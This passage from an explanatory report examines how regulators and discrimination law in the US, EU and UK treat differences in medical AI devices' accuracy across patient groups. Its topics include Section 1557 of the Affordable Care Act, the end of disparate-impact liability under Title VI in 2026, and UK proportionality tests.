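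The Act also treats missing data on sensitive traits differently. European privacy law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity, which can prevent developers from checking for a gap. Article 10 lets developers use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. Developers in Europe therefore have a weaker excuse for not checking, though the permission does not help if the hospital never recorded the data.

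These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted set their start date as August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028.

### Disclosure or a limit

If a regulator requires companies to disclose performance gaps but sets no limit on them, it leaves hospitals to make much of the decision about which gaps are acceptable. A hospital can decline to buy a device or warn its doctors about it, but usually can't retrain the model. Many hospitals would also struggle to interpret a table of subgroup results. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that small, rural and safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients, may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI systems. The patients for whom a device is most likely to perform worse may therefore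 depend on the hospitals least able to notice the gap.

A small hospital sees too few patients to judge performance gaps through local testing. The Disease X summary proposes a one-month trial at each new site. If a hospital tests 300 patients in that month and 20% have the disease, it will see 60 ill patients, and only six from a group that makes up a tenth of them. With six patients, the hospital could detect only a very large gap. The manufacturer and the regulator can combine results from many hospitals, so they are much better placed to judge.

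Opponents of a limit reply, much as Hoche and colleagues do, that no single number could suit every device. A limit on sensitivity, for example, would mean little for software that recommends a dose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes the related argument that the evidence required should depend on the risk, since generative devices range from information tools for patients to systems that can start clinical orders. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools.

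This is a good reason to reject a universal limit, but it doesn't rule out a separate limit for each device. The FDA already asks manufacturers to set clinically justified pass marks in advance for a study's main results. It could ask them to set limits for differences between groups in the same way, and to publish those limits with the reasons for them. Reviewers would have to reject limits that were too generous, because companies would have an interest in choosing limits their devices could meet.

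The Disease X study shows that it is feasible to demonstrate an acceptably small gap for large groups. Sensitivity was 2.4 points lower in Black patients than in white patients, and the 90% confidence interval for the gap would run from about zero to just under 5 points, so the device would narrowly pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the gap was 3.7 points and the interval would run from about −4 to 12, so even a study of 25,000 people could not show that the gap was acceptably small.

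Refusing to authorise the device for those patients because of a lack of data could deprive them of a useful device. The FDA could instead authorise it for them on condition that the manufacturer collects results from all its hospitals by a fixed date, with a label stating that nobody yet knows whether the device works as well for them as for other patients.

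## How discrimination law judges gaps

Even if the FDA authorised a model that misses 10% of ill patients in group A and 20% in group B, a hospital might break the law by using it. Discrimination law applies mostly to whoever treats the patients, and in US health care it covers only race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. A gap between patients scanned on old and new machines can therefore be unlawful only if it also creates a gap between groups defined by one of these traits, such as men and women.

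### Intent and effect

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. A hospital discriminates intentionally (US lawyers also speak of disparate treatment) if it treats patients worse because of a protected trait. It need not be hostile to them. Disparate impact is the doctrine under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, whatever anyone intended. US courts developed the test for it in employment cases from 1971 onwards, and it has three steps:

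1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it has a substantially worse effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant can justify the practice by showing that it serves an important and legitimate need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need about as well and do less harm to the group.

A claim of intentional discrimination over the care-management algorithm that predicted costs would probably fail, because nobody seems to have meant to exclude Black patients. An impact claim would be strong, since Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get a place in the program, which satisfies the first step. The health system could answer that places were limited and that the whole industry predicted costs. But a less harmful alternative existed, because changing the label the algorithm predicted removed most of the bias.

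These steps partly overlap with the ethical questions about harm and cause. At the first step, the claimant must show that the practice produced the unequal effect, which is different from explaining why the model works less well for the group. The developer's explanation matters only later, as part of a justification. The third step is close to asking whether anyone could reduce the gap without unreasonable expense or harm.

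The test has no set step for considering the care patients would get without the model. In the eye-disease case, a claimant could point to the algorithm's lower sensitivity in group M, and the hospital would have to show in its defence that human graders missed even more of that group's cases.

### The US rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it through regulations, which it rewrote in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024). One provision, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools". The term includes any tool that supports clinical decisions, from AI models to paper flowcharts for rationing ventilators. It also includes insurers' software for approving treatment, but not software that only handles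 billing or appointments.

The rule binds hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive HHS funding, the department's own health programmes, and the insurance exchanges set up under the Act. It usually doesn't cover companies that only sell software. HHS refused hospitals' request for protection when they use a tool as its developer intended. It also rejected the idea that FDA authorisation should be enough to show that a tool complies, because a device can become discriminatory once hospitals start using it.

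Section 92.210 bans discrimination through the use of these tools. It also requires reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool identified. Hospitals had until May 2025 to comply with the two reasonable-efforts requirements.

The duty to identify tools therefore depends on a model's inputs. A hospital can compile its list without measuring sensitivity for any group. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, argue that this approach will miss many biased systems. For example, the chest X-ray networks took only an image as input, so a hospital could leave them off its list however large their performance gaps were.

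La Cava and colleagues also cite the care-management algorithm, but it is a less convincing example because it used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to list it even though it left out race. Many clinical models use age, so the duty covers more race-blind models than one might expect. But it covers them only because they use age, and a hospital that listed a model for that reason might check only whether using age was justified.

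A race-blind model that falls outside the list is still subject to the general ban, which covers proxy discrimination. This occurs when another variable stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race. HHS did not require hospitals to search for proxies, because there are too many. But it said that a hospital that knows, or should know, that a tool could discriminate should consult public sources or question the developer. It gave the published research on pulse oximeters as one example of how hospitals might learn of a problem. An oximeter has no input for race, so hospitals would never have found it through the duty to identify tools.

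The National Health Law Program's commentary *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* warns that hospitals may respond to the rule by removing protected traits from their algorithms' inputs, which can leave the unequal effect in place. The group wanted HHS to put its caution about proxies in the rule itself rather than only in the preamble, where HHS explains its reasoning.

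### What counts as a justified use or a reasonable effort

HHS called race "highly suspect" as an input but thought age more likely to have a sound clinical purpose. A hospital using a tool that includes age might need to show only that the evidence supports including it. The preamble's clearest example involving race is the old kidney equation, which HHS said rested partly on discriminatory assumptions. A hospital could comply by switching to the race-free version.

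The rule does not ban race as an input. HHS wrote that hospitals may use tools that identify and address health disparities, provided that their use is not itself discriminatory. That condition leaves the status of some useful models uncertain. The UK diabetes model, for example, served Asian people better when it used ethnicity. A US hospital could probably defend a model like that, but it would have to list the model and be prepared to defend it. It would not have to list a less accurate model that used no protected trait. La Cava and colleagues fear that hospitals will therefore choose models that don't use protected traits, and that developers will stop building models that do.

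The standard of "reasonable efforts" depends on the hospital. HHS said it might consider the hospital's size and resources, whether it had modified the tool, what the developer had disclosed, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. It suggested written policies, staff training and monitoring but required none of them. This flexibility helps small hospitals but gives them little idea of when they have done enough. The review of the kidney equation alone took ten months, but according to La Cava and colleagues, HHS's cost estimate assumed that an organisation could review all its tools in one hour.

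HHS also did not specify which errors count as discrimination. Because fairness metrics usually conflict when prevalence differs between groups, any design could expose a hospital to a complaint. La Cava and colleagues object that a duty not to discriminate makes sense only if a non-discriminatory design is possible.

The rule also covers combinations of traits, which makes testing harder. La Cava and colleagues examined 198,823 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital. When they divided patients by sex, race, age and language together, only about 20% of the resulting groups were large enough to detect a difference between rates of 40% and 50%.

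### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed the affected provisions in a Federal Register notice in June 2026. Section 92.210 is not among them, and HHS confirmed in the notice that the rest of the rule remains in force.

The second change matters more for performance gaps. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. In July 2026 HHS announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect. The Department of Justice (2025) had already done the same, after an executive order from President Trump.

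LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, describes three provisions that HHS removed. One banned criteria and methods that had discriminatory effects. Another required organisations that had discriminated in the past to take action to overcome the effects. The third allowed them to give special consideration to race in order to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so patients could not have made up for the gap in enforcement by suing. LeadingAge concludes that people with such claims now have effectively no recourse under that law.

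The table sets out what remains.

| Rule or claim | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty to identify tools with protected inputs | In force for all six traits |
| Duty to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools | In force, but probably narrower for race, colour and national origin |
| Impact claims based on race, colour or national origin | HHS no longer recognises them under Title VI |
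| Impact claims based on disability | HHS's regulations still cover effects, but whether the statute does is disputed |
| Impact claims based on age | HHS's regulations still cover effects, with exceptions for necessary uses of age |
| Impact claims based on sex | Weaker, because HHS's regulations have no general clause on effects |

The July rule removed the effects test from the Title VI regulations but left the wording of section 92.210 alone. Section 92.210 bans "discrimination" without defining it. For specific prohibited practices, another section of the 2024 rule, 92.101, refers hospitals to the regulations under four older laws, which for race are the Title VI regulations. A hospital must therefore still list a model that uses race, but HHS will probably treat an unequal effect as a violation only if it finds intent to discriminate. A claimant could argue that Section 1557 has a broader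 standard of its own, and a court might agree.

There is a similar dispute over whether Section 504, the disability statute, allows impact claims. In *CVS v. Doe*, people with HIV challenged an insurance plan that made them get their medicines by mail order. They argued that this disproportionately harmed people with HIV, because they could no longer talk to a pharmacist and might lose their privacy. CVS (2020) replied in a court brief that Section 504 allows no impact claims, though it noted that the Supreme Court had once assumed, without deciding, that the statute allows some. According to CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, the Supreme Court later dismissed the case, which left the question open.

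### The arguments over the change

The government mainly argues that Congress prohibited only intentional discrimination in Title VI and that regulations cannot go further. The Commerce Department gave this reason, along with constitutional concerns, for a parallel change to its own regulations (Federal Register, 2026). HHS added a practical argument, that liability for effects encourages organisations to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. The director of its civil rights office said it would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". According to LeadingAge, HHS also said that the old provisions confused funding recipients and raised their costs.

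Critics respond that neutral policies can do as much damage as deliberate discrimination. In response to the Justice Department's rule, NHeLP argued that patients should not have to prove intent to challenge practices that delay their treatment, and objected that the public had no chance to comment. According to a historical account from the Milbank Memorial Fund, the impact test existed because lawmakers knew that racially neutral choices about how to run a programme could still have serious adverse consequences, and later laws on age, disability and sex followed the same model.

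The statutory argument is for courts to settle. The practical argument has some force if HHS expects statistical parity, because that would give hospitals a reason to flag the wrong patients. It is much weaker when the comparison is between ill patients. For example, changing the care-management algorithm's label did not require anyone to consider a patient's race.

An intent test is also poorly suited to algorithms, because the most harmful gaps tend to come from labels chosen for convenience, missing data and a single threshold for all groups, none of which requires anyone to have a view about race. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intent. But US courts generally take intent to mean acting because of the effect on a group, and knowing about the effect is not enough. A hospital that kept a biased model only because replacing it was expensive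 would probably not have acted with intent under that definition.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

Indirect discrimination in European law is closely related to disparate impact. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers health care, it occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The UK's Equality Act 2010 similarly requires the practice to be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Under both laws, the organisation has to prove the justification.

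Discrimination laws differ in what they cover. The Equality Act applies to health services and protects traits including race, sex, disability and, for adults, age. The EU's directive on age and disability covers only employment, so patients' protection on those grounds depends largely on national law. The EU AI Act's duty to look for bias in training data is separate from these rules.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to show why a disparity exists. Older civil servants and those from ethnic minorities had lower pass rates in a test for promotion, and nobody knew the reason. A patient could likewise rely on a gap in sensitivity without knowing whether it came from noise, faulty labels or too little data, though the cause would matter when the hospital tried to justify the gap.

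Proportionality also adds a step that the US test lacks. A 2015 case concerned an electricity company in Bulgaria that had placed meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice told the national court to consider whether other measures would work. Even if none would, the national court had to decide whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the aim. A European court could therefore reject a model with a severe gap even if no better model existed, whereas the hospital would normally win under the three US steps.

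Public bodies in Britain, including NHS hospitals, must also give due regard to equality when they make decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept that as an excuse. The duty is nearly the reverse of section 92.210 because it depends on how the software performs for different groups, not on its inputs. However, it only requires public bodies to investigate and consider a performance gap, and sets no limit on the gap's size.

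### Groups A and B under each system

If A and B are racial groups and the hospital's model does not use race, the legal outcome would depend on the alternatives available.

| Situation | UK or EU indirect discrimination | US, as HHS now enforces Title VI |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone catch 75% of cases in both groups, and no better model exists | Probably justified, since withdrawing the model would miss ten more cases in B | Lawful without proof of intent |
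| Doctors alone catch 82% in both groups | Hard to justify relying on the model alone in B, where it misses four more cases than doctors would | Lawful without proof of intent |
| The developer offers a version that catches 90% in A and 88% in B at the same price | Very hard to justify keeping the old version | Lawful without proof of intent, though refusing the new version might be evidence of it |

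Before July 2026, HHS could have reached much the same results as a British court by applying the three steps. It still could if A and B were age groups, because its age regulations continue to cover effects. Whether the same 20 extra missed cases require a justification therefore depends on which trait defines the groups.

Neither system settles the harder choices. Patients in A could complain that half of their flags are false alarms, compared with a third in B, and a court would have to decide which disadvantage was worse. If the only alternative were the 84/82 model, which finds more cases in B but fewer in A, a US court might find that this model does not serve the hospital's aim equally well. A European court would weigh the gain in B against the loss in A, with no legal rule for doing so.

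The way a hospital repairs a gap can also be unlawful. Lowering the threshold only for patients in B would find more of their cases, but it would openly treat patients differently by race. In the United States, a patient from A who did not get a test could allege intentional discrimination, and HHS has removed the provision that allowed special consideration of race. In Britain, the patient could allege direct race discrimination, which a hospital cannot justify as proportionate, although the Equality Act permits some positive action for disadvantaged groups. Retraining the model on more patients from B, or correcting a faulty label, carries much less legal risk because the hospital can apply one model and one threshold to everyone.
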